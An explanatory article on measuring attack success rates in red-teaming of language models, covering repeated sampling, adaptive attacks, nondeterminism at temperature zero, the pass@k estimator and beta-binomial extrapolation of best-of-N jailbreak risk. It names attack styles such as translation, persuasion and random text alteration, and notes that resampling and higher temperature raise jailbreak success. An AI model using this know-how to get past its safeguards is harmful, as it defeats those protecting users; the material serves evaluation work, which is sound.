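# Adaptive and fixed query strategies for estimating whether any of several attempts succeeds against a language model

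## What an any-success rate measures

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud. In red teaming, testers try to obtain the forbidden answers anyway, and they usually report the result as a single percentage, the attack success rate. This rate depends on how many tries the tester allows for each forbidden answer and how the tester chooses them. It is an any-success rate if the tester allows several tries and one success is enough.

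Take a test with 100 forbidden results and invented but plausible numbers. The tester sends the model five queries in pursuit of each result, 500 in all, and 60 of the 500 answers contain what the tester was after. The successes cluster. Seventy of the forbidden results never appear, 16 appear once, six appear twice, four appear three times, and four appear every time. Of the 100 opening queries, ten succeed. The same records yield three different rates:

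| Quantity | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single-query rate | 10 of 100 opening queries | 10% |
| Share of all attempts that succeed | 60 of 500 queries | 12% |
| Any-success rate at 5 | 30 of 100 forbidden results | 30% |

A goal is one forbidden result, and an attempt is one query with its answer. A judge (a person, a program or another language model) labels each answer a success or a failure. The budget, k, is the maximum number of attempts the tester allows per goal, which is five here. A run is a sequence of attempts at one goal that starts fresh and ends at the first success or after k attempts.

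The tester in the example kept querying after a success, but many testers stop there. Suppose ten goals first succeeded on attempt one, seven on attempt two, five on attempt three, four on attempt four and four on attempt five. Stopping at each first success would then have taken 425 queries and produced 30 successes, so the share of successful attempts would drop from 12% to 7%. The any-success rate would stay at 30% because it is the share of goals with at least one success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, complain that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because it suggests a fraction of attacks, while the published figures are mostly fractions of goals.

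In symbols, let Yᵢₜ be 1 if the judge labels attempt t at goal i a success and 0 otherwise. With n goals, the observed any-success rate at k is

A(k) = (1/n) × Σᵢ max(Yᵢ₁, …, Yᵢₖ).

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an equivalent definition that also allows a run to stop early.

The 30% is an estimate of the chance that at least one of five attempts, made in a stated manner, succeeds on a goal of the kind the 100 items represent. That chance is the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a clinical trial, where the survival rate among enrolled patients matters as evidence about patients in general. To define the estimand, they ask for a success criterion, a distribution of goals, and the conditions of the attack, including its resources. Moving from one attempt to five changes the estimand rather than making the old estimate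 more precise.

In an experiment from the same paper, the team tested the chat versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. They drew 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 decoding settings, varying temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, among other things. The single-query rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the any-success rate at 49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became slightly less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, and a small chance per draw adds up to a substantial chance of at least one success in 49 draws.

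An any-success rate also doesn't measure how reliably a success can be repeated. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes a stricter measure that counts a query only if all k evaluations of it give a harmful result. In the example, four goals succeed on all five attempts, so the stricter rate would be 4%.

### Four ways of querying

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a decoder picks one. In deterministic decoding, also called greedy decoding or temperature zero, the decoder always picks the most probable token. Otherwise it picks a token at random according to the probabilities.

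Sending the same query repeatedly under deterministic decoding suits a regression test, which checks that an update has not changed old behaviour. If the model used to refuse a query and now complies, the tester wants to be able to attribute the change to the update. The only randomness is in which goals the test set includes. The answer should depend on the query alone, so repeating the query must give the same result. The any-success rate at 5 then equals the single-query rate, and sending five queries for each of 100 goals provides no more information than sending one for each. Counting the 500 queries as separate observations would give an error margin less than half as wide as the data support.

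A fixed list of different queries tests coverage, meaning whether any attack on the list succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues tested one list that translated each request into four low-resource languages and another that applied five persuasion techniques. With deterministic decoding, the choice of list and goals determines the result. That result applies only to the list tested, unless the tester drew the list from a wider collection by a known method, which testers rarely do.

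Repeated sampling means sending a model the same query many times, or sending queries drawn at random from one fixed source, while the model samples its tokens at random. The practical question is whether a persistent user with no particular skill can succeed by simply asking again. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times each, in their original wording and at their software's default temperature. In their main benchmark, none of the unaltered requests had counted as a success against this model. With 100 answers per request, half of the requests had at least one success according to a language-model judge using a published scoring guide, and all of them did according to a simple check for refusal phrases. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, so the 100% figure is not a credible measure of harm. The 50% figure is more plausible, but the study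 did not establish the judge's accuracy.

An adaptive strategy represents an opponent who learns, so each query can depend on the answers to earlier ones. Both the model's answers and the opponent's choices may be random, and an early answer can change every later query, so the attempts within a run are generally not independent. Real methods often mix strategies. One attack in the same benchmark made up to nine attempts, in three separate sequences of up to three, with a second model revising the query within each sequence. The attack was adaptive within each sequence, but running three sequences was closer to repetition.

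All of this assumes that each run starts fresh. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists earlier conversation, stored memory, retrieved documents and hidden instructions among the inputs that can differ between two apparently identical calls. A tester who repeats a question within one continuing chat sends a different input each time, because the model also receives its own earlier refusals.

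### Two senses of "deterministic"

Writers in this literature use "deterministic" to describe both the model's answer and the tester's plan, which causes confusion. An answer is deterministic if the query fully determines it. A plan is deterministic, also called a fixed strategy, if the tester chooses every query before seeing any answer. Either property can occur without the other.

| | Decoder takes the most probable token | Decoder samples |
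|---|---|---|
| Tester settles all queries beforehand | The whole test should replay exactly | Same queries each time, different answers |
| Tester chooses queries after seeing answers | A run replays exactly if the tester's own method involves no chance | Queries and answers both differ from run to run |

The translation attack of Nguyen and colleagues belongs in the upper right cell because they chose the four languages in advance but sampled the answers. Monteuuis and colleagues ran three attacks that belong in the lower row because they revise their queries as they go. They set the tested model's temperature to 0, 0.5 and 1. At temperature 0, the answers were meant to be deterministic, but the plan was still adaptive.

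A starting value, called the seed, determines the sequence of numbers a computer uses to pick random tokens. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a sampling decoder with a fixed seed reproduces its output if the model, the full input and the numerical environment stay the same. A tester who keeps the temperature at 0.8 but resets the seed to the same value before every query may therefore collect five copies of one answer and mistake them for five independent samples.

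### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding is often not reproducible on ordinary servers, although *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) observes that much evaluation practice assumes it is. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of the variation to the way servers group requests. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which its low-level programs, called kernels, add numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which an outside tester can neither control nor see. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, and the rest of the answer then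 continues from a different token.

An AI company sent one harmless request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 had one token and eight had another. After the company rewrote the kernels so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

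Besides grouping, prefix caching, the reuse of work already done on the opening part of a prompt, can also make answers differ. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds this effect even when requests are sent strictly one at a time, so that no other user's request can interfere. In a test of commercial services, Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times at temperature zero. The answers matched exactly in 98.5% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 but in only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Temperature zero evidently does little by itself to guarantee identical answers, and the match rate varies by model.

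Operators could remove much of this variation, but the model would run more slowly. In a speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, a batch that took 26 seconds with standard software took 42 seconds with an improved deterministic version. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a case where a single request needing determinism slowed its whole batch, cutting throughput by 56%, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why deterministic serving is largely limited to debugging and verification.

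A difference in wording affects an any-success rate only if it changes the judge's label, and label changes are much less common than wording changes. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared small open models at temperature zero under different batch conditions. Automatic scoring flagged 63 possible changes between refusing and complying. One person reviewed them manually and judged 17 genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16% over the full set. A rerun of 55 flagged cases, drawn from safety prompts and ordinary control questions, reproduced 22 label changes with standard kernels and none with batch-invariant ones.

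*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports much higher figures. Across 876 harmful prompts and four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label at least once in five greedy runs. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Larsen used three labels (refusal, partial help and compliance), gave each prompt five chances to change, and did not check the changes by hand. Some of the changes came from the judge. For one model, at least 9 of the 81 prompts that changed label had received five identical answers. Kadadekar's number is the better guide to how often batching alone turns a refusal into compliance, at least for small models, while Larsen's is closer to what a tester using an automatic judge will record.

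Repeated queries to a hosted model at temperature zero are best treated as repeated sampling with a small, unknown amount of randomness. Most goals will give the same outcome all five times, but a few near the boundary between success and failure will not. Saving the full answers lets a tester check how many were identical and whether a changed label came from the model or the judge.

### Small budgets, and a rate that cannot fall

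Budgets of 3, 5 or 10 attempts are common because each attempt requires a query and a judgement. An adaptive attempt also requires a person or program to write the next query after the last answer arrives. Even with 20 settings per prompt, Larsen had 70,080 answers to label. Human testers are slower still, since a person who makes five attempts at each of 100 goals must write 500 queries and read 500 answers. Hosted services also limit how fast a customer can send requests, and their terms may forbid this kind of testing, which is why Monteuuis and colleagues attacked only open-weight models. On their own hardware, they could let one automated method try up to 10,000 variants of a query.

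Finding out whether a model ever gives a forbidden answer takes more samples than finding out its typical answer. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt because the majority label among three agreed with the majority among all 20 about 95% of the time. But when a prompt produced one harmful answer in 20 and the majority were refusals, three answers picked at random from the 20 would include the harmful one only 15% of the time.

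The budget, whatever its size, should be set before testing begins, as Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) urge in *EvalSafetyGap*, their survey of evaluation research. A tester free to choose k afterwards can pick the rate to report, because A(k) can only stay level or rise as k grows. Each goal contributes the largest value in its list of zeros and ones, and lengthening the list cannot lower that value. In the opening example, the any-success rate is 10% at one attempt, then 17%, 22%, 26% and 30% at two to five attempts. Reordering a fixed list of queries would change the intermediate figures but not the last one, provided that each query still drew the same answer. If the queries were identical and the answers and labels were deterministic, the rate would stay the same at every k.

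The guarantee holds only when the judge labels every attempt and a recorded success is never removed. Some procedures generate many answers but evaluate only a few. Nguyen and colleagues ran a nine-attempt attack that passed only the three final revisions to the last stage of selection, so an earlier success could go uncounted. The guarantee also doesn't cover comparisons between two separate tests, because the test with the larger budget can have a lower success rate by chance. An adaptive opponent who knows that ten attempts are available may also use the early ones to explore, so the success rate after five attempts of a ten-attempt test can be lower than the same opponent would achieve with a budget of five.

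## Estimating the rate when queries are fixed in advance

If the tester chooses every query before seeing any answers, fairly simple arithmetic gives the any-success rate. The arithmetic depends on whether the queries differ or repeat. It also goes wrong in a few predictable ways, mostly because some goals are much easier than others.

### Bounds for a list of different queries

Suppose a tester applies the same five attacks to each of 100 goals, and each attack succeeds on ten of them. If all five succeed on the same ten goals, the any-success rate is 10%. If no two attacks succeed on the same goal, it is 50%. In general, writing rⱼ for the share of goals on which query j succeeds,

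max(r₁, …, rₖ) ≤ A(k) ≤ min(1, r₁ + … + rₖ).

The rate is at least that of the best single query, because every goal that query reaches counts as a success. It is at most the sum of the individual queries' rates, because the sum counts each reached goal at least once.

Multiplying the failure rates gives a figure between these limits. Each attack misses 90% of the goals, so five independent attacks would all miss 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the any-success rate would be 41%. Attacks are independent if one attack's success on a goal doesn't change the probability that another will succeed on it. This is rarely plausible because several attacks tend to succeed on the same easy goals, which lowers the rate below 41%. The rate can exceed 41% if each attack works on goals where the others fail.

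In the example that opened the previous section, five attempts at each of 100 goals produced 60 successes. At most 60% of the goals could therefore have had a success, but only 30% did, because half of the successes fell on goals that already had one. Assuming that attempts were independent and each succeeded at the average rate of 12% would have given an estimate of 47%.

Five published success rates therefore aren't enough to calculate the share of goals on which at least one of the five attacks would succeed. A tester needs the label for each query on each goal, and can then count the goals with at least one success. The same labels show how many goals each query succeeds on that all earlier queries failed on, which helps the tester decide whether a longer list is worth using.

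If the model samples its answers, one pass through the list gives only one random outcome, so the tester may want to send each query several times. Let pᵢⱼ be the chance that query j succeeds on goal i. If each of the k queries is sent in a fresh session, the chance of at least one success on goal i is 1 − (1 − pᵢ₁) × … × (1 − pᵢₖ). If the first of two queries succeeded in two of ten tries and the second in one of ten, the estimate is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. This estimate is right on average because the two failure rates come from separate samples. If all k attempts use the same query, its failure rate is estimated from a single set of answers, and raising that estimate to the kth power gives a biased result.

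### Repeating one query, and the error of averaging first

Take one goal and let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each of k attempts independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 41% when p is 10% and k is 5. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 answers. The formula also applies to queries drawn at random from one fixed source, with p as the average chance of success over the queries in that source.

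The formula applies to one goal at a time. A common mistake is to put the average rate over all goals into it. Suppose 20 of 100 goals have p = 0.5 and the other 80 have p = 0. The average is 10%, so the formula gives 41% for five attempts. But the 80 impossible goals stay impossible however often the tester asks. Each of the other 20 has a 97% chance of at least one success, so the true rate is 0.2 × 0.97, or 19.4%. The gap widens as the budget grows:

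| Attempts per goal | Formula applied to the 10% average | True any-success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 88% | 20% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 20% |

The error always runs in this direction because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is a concave function of p (its curve bends downwards). Raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds 41 points to the chance of success in five attempts, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about two. Goals with a high p would probably succeed within five attempts anyway, so their higher p adds too little to the average to make up for the goals near zero. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function's values is never higher than its value at the average input. The two are equal at every budget only if all goals have the same p.

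The 41% chance of at least one success is correct if the tester picks a new goal at random for each of the five attempts, because each attempt then has a 10% chance of success. A company may need this figure to estimate whether any of the next five unrelated harmful requests will get through, but the figure is wrong for an opponent who keeps asking for the same thing.

The error can be very large in real data. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs, on 164 programming problems. A program counted as a success if it passed a set of automatic checks. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Putting 28.8% into the formula would have predicted that it solved all of them with 100 samples. The problems varied widely in difficulty. Three printed in the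 paper had success chances of 90%, 17% and 0.5% per sample. With 100 samples, Codex is practically certain to solve each of the first two at least once, but has only a 39% chance of solving the third.

### The pass@k estimator

In practice, the tester has to estimate p from samples. The obvious method is to take n samples for a goal, count the c successes, and put c/n into the formula. From here on, n is the number of samples per goal rather than the number of goals. Doing this separately for each goal avoids the averaging error but introduces another error.

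Chen and colleagues proposed the estimator that is now standard in code generation, where the any-success rate goes by the name pass@k. They credit the metric itself to Kulal and colleagues (2019), who generated k programs per problem and counted the problems with at least one that worked. Chen and colleagues objected that this gives noisy results. They generated 200 programs per problem instead, even though they reported budgets of at most 100, and calculated for each problem

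1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain only failures. Subtracting it from one leaves the share with at least one success.

Any set of k independent samples contains a success with probability exactly 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging over all such sets reduces the noise without changing the expected value, so the estimator is unbiased. For a goal with p = 0.1 and a budget of five attempts, using ten samples instead of five cuts the standard deviation of the estimate from 49 percentage points to 33.

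If one of ten samples is a success and the budget is five, 126 of the 252 possible sets of five include the success, so the estimate is 50%. Putting p = c/n = 0.1 into 1 − (1 − p)^5 instead gives 41%. This estimate is lower because it treats the samples as drawn with replacement, so the same failure can come up more than once, leaving fewer chances to draw the success.

Substituting c/n for p makes the estimated any-success rate too low, whereas averaging over goals first made it too high. Both errors come from the bend in the curve. Averaging first ignores real differences between goals. With substitution, there is only one true p, but c/n varies around it by chance, and the calculation treats that variation as real. If p is 0.1, ten samples will sometimes contain no success and sometimes two or three. The low estimates of p reduce the result more than the high ones raise it, so the average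 result is 35%, although the true rate is 41%.

The tester should apply the estimator to each goal separately and then average the results. Pooling the counts first repeats the original mistake. In the earlier example, where 20 goals are possible, ten samples per goal would yield about 100 successes in 1,000 samples, and applying the estimator to those totals gives 41% again.

The number of samples must also not depend on the results. A tester who stops at the first success always has c equal to zero or one, and a success on the first attempt makes c/n equal 100%. Under this stopping rule, the observed any-success rate at the planned budget remains valid, as the previous section showed, but the subset estimator does not. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) also warns against counting n different checks run on a single program as n samples. A similar mistake in red teaming would be to treat ten different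 attacks as ten draws from one source. The calculation would still give the average result for five attacks picked at random from those ten, but it would not predict the result for five new attacks.

The estimator is unbiased, but its estimate for a single goal can be unreliable. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the estimator returns zero at every budget when no sample succeeds, even though the true rate may be above zero. A goal with p = 0.1 produces no success in ten samples 35% of the time. Ten failures in a row are compatible, at the 95% level, with a p as high as 26%, which would mean a 78% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The estimator therefore works best as an average over many goals. Judging the precision of that average requires standard errors that account for the grouping of attempts by goal.

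### Why temperature can matter only after many attempts

The spread of p across goals also explains why Chouldechova and colleagues found that Llama 2's any-success rate rose with temperature while its single-query rate barely moved. They were re-examining a study by Huang and colleagues (2023), who sampled eight answers at each of 49 decoding settings and counted a prompt as broken if the best of the 392 answers succeeded. Huang and colleagues concluded that certain settings made models more vulnerable, but their design changed both the setting and the number of attempts.

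Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers per prompt at every setting to separate the effect of drawing more answers from the effect of changing the settings. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, above the original maximum of 1.0. For the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the single-query success rate changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures.

A higher temperature can raise the any-success rate without changing the single-query rate. Suppose that at low temperature 20 of 100 goals always succeed and 80 never do. The single-query rate and the any-success rate are then both 20% at every budget. Now suppose that a higher temperature lowers the 20 easy goals to p = 0.92 and raises the 80 hard ones to p = 0.02. The single-query rate is still 20%, because the total decrease across the easy goals equals the total increase across the hard ones. But within 49 attempts,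 each easy goal is still practically certain to succeed at least once, and each hard goal now has a 63% chance, so the any-success rate at 49 attempts rises from 20% to 70%.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe the change as a rise in the entropy of the per-prompt success rates, meaning that the rates are spread over more values. In the invented example, the change makes the goals more alike, not more unequal, which is why the any-success rate moves up towards the figure that the formula gives for the average. At large budgets, the any-success rate depends mainly on how many goals have success rates at or very near zero.

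The team found the same pattern with a second set of 160 prompts. The pattern was less clear for the smaller 7-billion-parameter chat model, whose single-query rate rose more with temperature. So even within this experiment, decoding settings made some difference to a single attempt. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and newer models may respond to temperature differently.

Results from code generation independently support this mechanism. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their smaller models was 0.2 when it had a single attempt and 0.8 when it had 100. They attributed this to the greater variety of answers at higher temperatures, since only one of the 100 programs has to be correct. The description of a red-team test's estimand should therefore include the temperature, and a temperature chosen to measure the single-query rate may badly understate a persistent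 user's chance of at least one success.

### Predicting budgets larger than the sample

The subset estimator works only when n is at least k. A tester with ten samples per goal cannot use it to estimate the rate for 100 attempts, and taking 1,000 samples for each of several hundred goals requires hundreds of thousands of queries. Predicting the rate when k is larger than n requires an assumption about how p varies over goals, especially near zero, where the samples provide the least information.

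One approach is to plot the any-success rate against the budget on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to distrust this method. The points on the plot all come from the same samples and differ in precision, whereas ordinary line-fitting assumes independent, equally precise points. The relation may also not be a straight line, or may become one only at budgets beyond the data. For example, if the share of failures is the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small term that shrinks slowly, a short test will mainly measure the first term, while the second determines the failure rate at large budgets.

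Kazdan and colleagues instead model the spread of p with a beta distribution and fit it to the success counts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of model to attacks on language models and derives a simple law for large budgets. The beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β, with an average of α/(α + β). When α is below one, the curve piles up near zero, and the smaller α is, the more goals have tiny chances of success.

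The first step is to fit α and β. For a goal with c successes in n attempts, the model gives the probability of that count as

P(c) = C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, which here serves as a scaling constant. This is the beta-binomial distribution. Multiplying the probabilities for all goals gives the likelihood, and a computer searches for the α and β that make it largest. A simpler method would treat each c/n as the goal's true rate and fit a curve to those values. But zero successes in ten could come from a goal with p = 0 or from one with p = 0.05, and the beta-binomial likelihood takes both possibilities into account.

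Next comes the any-success rate. A goal with chance p survives k attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives an exact product for the share of goals with no success:

1 − A(k) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails on a goal where all earlier ones failed. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the first attempt succeeds on 9.1% of goals. The second through fifth attempts succeed on 7.4%, 6.3%, 5.4% and 4.8% of the goals remaining at each step. These rates fall because the easier goals drop out, which lowers the average chance of success among the rest, even though no goal becomes harder. Multiplying the five failure chances leaves 71.1% of goals without a success, so the any-success rate at 5 is 28.9%.

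When k is large, the product comes close to a constant times a power of k:

1 − A(k) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α).

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The paper writes N for the budget, so this is an N^(−α) law. In the example, the constant is 1.69, and each tenfold increase in the budget leaves about 40% of the remaining goals unbroken.

| Attempts per goal | Exact beta model | Large-budget law | Formula applied to the average |
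|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.9% | 11.3% | 37.9% |
| 20 | 52.4% | 49.0% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 73.2% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 89.3% | 100% |

In this example, the law is useless at five attempts and still off by three percentage points at 20. Feng and colleagues state that its error stays below about 1% from 20 attempts on when α is below 1 and β is below 2, a range they describe as common, but only two of the twelve pairs of values in their results fall within it. Their correction for small budgets replaces k with k + β + (α − 1)/2 and gives 28.9% at five attempts, which matches the exact product. Since a computer can evaluate the product directly, a tester with a budget of 3, 5 or 10 attempts has little reason to use the uncorrected law.

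The last step removes the constant. The tester has already observed the any-success rate at n attempts and can extend the curve from there:

A(k) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/k)^α.

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator. It needs only the observed rate and α, so errors in β matter less, and using the observed rate can correct part of the error if the beta curve doesn't fit perfectly. In the example, 26.4% of goals have not succeeded after 100 attempts, and multiplying by 0.1^0.4 leaves 10.5% after 1,000, very close to the exact result. Anchoring at five attempts works less well because the curve has not yet reached its final shape. It would predict a success rate of 78.6% at 100 attempts, when the model's true value is 73.6%.

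### How well the predictions held up

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They used all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automatic judges. For each combination, they ran 10,000 independent attempts at every request to establish the true rate at budgets of up to 1,000 attempts. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request, used them to predict the rate at 1,000, and repeated this five times.

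The comparison method puts each goal's c/n into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and averages the results over goals. Its estimates were 12.04 percentage points below the true rate on average and never above it. The method treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible, although a success chance of one in 500 per attempt would give that goal an 86% chance of at least one success in 1,000. The error from substituting c/n for p was a few percentage points at a budget of five, but it becomes serious when the target number of attempts is ten times the number sampled.

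The paper's abstract gives the anchored estimator's average error as 1.66 points, but its introduction gives 1.25. The twelve individual results average 1.66, so the abstract is right. A separate comparison of budgets gives an error of 1.8 points for the same sample size and target.

Even the average error of 1.66 points makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. In six of the twelve combinations the true rate was above 97%, so any sensible prediction would have been close. The average error in the other six was 2.5 points. The largest was 6.05, for an attack that randomly alters the text of a request, where the prediction was 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety estimate.

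The smaller query budgets are closer to what most testers can use. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the method used ten attempts per goal to predict a success rate of 93.05% at 50 attempts. The true rate was 93.3%, and the comparison method predicted 70.6%. The team chose this combination and one other because their success rates approached 100% quickly. For the other, the method predicted 98.2% from ten attempts, and the true rate was 96.4%.

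These errors also describe predictions for the same 159 goals that supplied the data, so they leave out the uncertainty from having tested those goals rather than others. If the attack succeeds on 74% of the 159 goals, the choice of goals alone adds a margin of roughly seven points either way. The paper's confidence interval for the anchored estimator accounts for uncertainty in α but not in the observed rate, so it is too narrow for generalising beyond the test set. Feng and colleagues caution that α and β describe a particular set of goals under a particular attack, model and judge.

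Spreading attempts over more goals helps with this and can also help with fitting the curve. In a simulation with α = 0.4, β = 4 and 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals. The pattern was weaker in the real data. With about 800 total attempts, the average error was 3.0 points for 80 goals with ten attempts each, 3.5 for 40 goals with twenty, and 3.4 for 159 goals with five.

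Kazdan and colleagues suggest dividing the attempts unequally among goals. After each result, their procedure gives the next sample to the goal that looks hardest, because goals with very low chances of success determine the rate at large budgets. The beta-binomial likelihood remains valid because the chance of success on each goal stays fixed, even though the choice of goal depends on earlier results. The subset estimator is no longer valid, since the number of samples now depends on the outcomes. In their simulations, the procedure helped most when a few hard goals were mixed with many easy ones, but they found it difficult to isolate a benefit in their real datasets.

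### When the ranking of attacks changes

Because α sets how quickly an attack reaches the remaining goals, which of two attacks does better can depend on the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues compared the random text-alteration attack with ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a specially trained model, against GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM was ahead on the first attempt, but the random attack had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the random attack had reached 92.6% of goals and ADV-LLM 75.2%.

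The fitted parameters explain the reversal. For ADV-LLM, α was 0.16 and β was 0.44, which implies a single-query success rate of about 27%. With these values, goals are split between very easy and nearly impossible, so the attack does well on the first query but gains little from later ones. The random attack had α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, which implies a lower single-query rate of about 15%, but fewer of its goals had chances close to zero. Both the law and the measured curves show that risk grows faster with more attempts when α is larger, although one passage of the paper states the opposite.

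A comparison at one attempt can therefore favour the attack that is less likely to succeed over many attempts. Likewise, a comparison at 1,000 attempts may be of little use to a tester with a budget of three or five. The budget in the comparison should match the threat the tester has in mind.

The same formula can also estimate how many attempts an attack needs to reach a chosen rate. From 200 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted that three combinations would need 466, 382 and 197 attempts to reach 95%. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These estimates are much more sensitive to α than predictions of the rate are. In the worked example, extending the curve from 100 attempts gives about 6,400 attempts to reach 95%. If α were estimated at 0.35 instead of 0.4, the result would be about 11,600.

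### What the beta model assumes

Under a beta distribution, every goal has a nonzero chance of success, so the model predicts that every goal will eventually succeed and that the any-success rate will approach 100%. This may be false if, for example, a separate filter always blocks certain requests. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of goals can never succeed, so the rate levels off at 1 − π. But 100 failures in a row are almost as likely when p is one in 10,000 as when it is zero, so the data may not determine π. The assumption about whether some goals can never succeed then matters most at budgets for which the tester has no data.

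The beta curve also didn't fit the data perfectly. It passed the paper's statistical checks for nine of the twelve combinations, was marginal for one and failed for two. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits to borderline results or to too many goals with rates near 0 or 1. The predictions for those three combinations were off by 0.5, 2.3 and 6.05 points, so a poor fit didn't always mean a bad prediction. A judge's false positives could also distort the fit, because a few wrong labels make an impossible goal look merely difficult.

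*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) loosens one of these restrictions for reasoning questions. It gives each question its own beta distribution, centred on its predicted chance of success, rather than using one distribution for all of them. A red-team tester could similarly use what they know about each goal to predict its chance of success, but they would need enough data to make those predictions reliable.

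All of these methods assume that the attempts at a given goal are independent and have the same chance of success, p. Feng and colleagues treat sending attempts in sequence as equivalent to sending them all at once, which is reasonable for attacks that generate each query without looking at earlier answers. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that depend on the history of attempts, including adaptive attacks. A single p cannot describe a goal if the chance of success changes between attempts. It may rise when an opponent learns from a refusal, or fall when an opponent keeps refining a bad idea.

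## Estimating the rate when queries adapt, and why pooling fails

If a tester reads each answer before writing the next query, the chance of success can change from one attempt to the next. The tester can still calculate the any-success rate, but only one attempt at a time, using the runs that have not yet succeeded. Pooling is a shortcut that combines the attempts from all goals and runs into one sample and treats them as independent. It discards the order of the attempts and the goal each one belonged to, and the any-success rate depends on both.

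### The conditional success rate

Let hₜ be the conditional success rate at attempt t, the chance that attempt t succeeds if all earlier attempts in the run failed. A run without any success has to fail on the first attempt, then fail on the second after failing on the first, and so on up to attempt k. Multiplying these chances gives the chance of complete failure, so the any-success rate is

A(k) = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ).

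Each factor is conditional on the earlier failures, so the formula doesn't require the attempts to be independent. If every hₜ equals the same p, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose three testers each succeed on 10% of first attempts:

| Tester | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Any-success rate at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from refusals | 10% | 30% | 40% | 62% |
| Keeps refining a bad idea | 10% | 2% | 1% | 13% |
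| Makes independent attempts | 10% | 10% | 10% | 27% |

Someone who knew only the first-attempt rate and assumed independence would predict 27% for all three. That is less than half the true rate for the first tester and twice the rate for the second. Averaging over unequal goals always makes an estimate too high, but ignoring adaptation can make it too high or too low. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that the independence formula may not describe an adaptive attack.

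To estimate hₜ, the tester divides the number of first successes at attempt t by the number of runs that reached attempt t. The example with 100 goals and 30 eventual successes gives these figures:

| Attempt | Runs with no earlier success | First successes | Conditional rate | Any-success rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 90 | 7 | 7.8% | 17% |
| 3 | 83 | 5 | 6.0% | 22% |
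| 4 | 78 | 4 | 5.1% | 26% |
| 5 | 74 | 4 | 5.4% | 30% |

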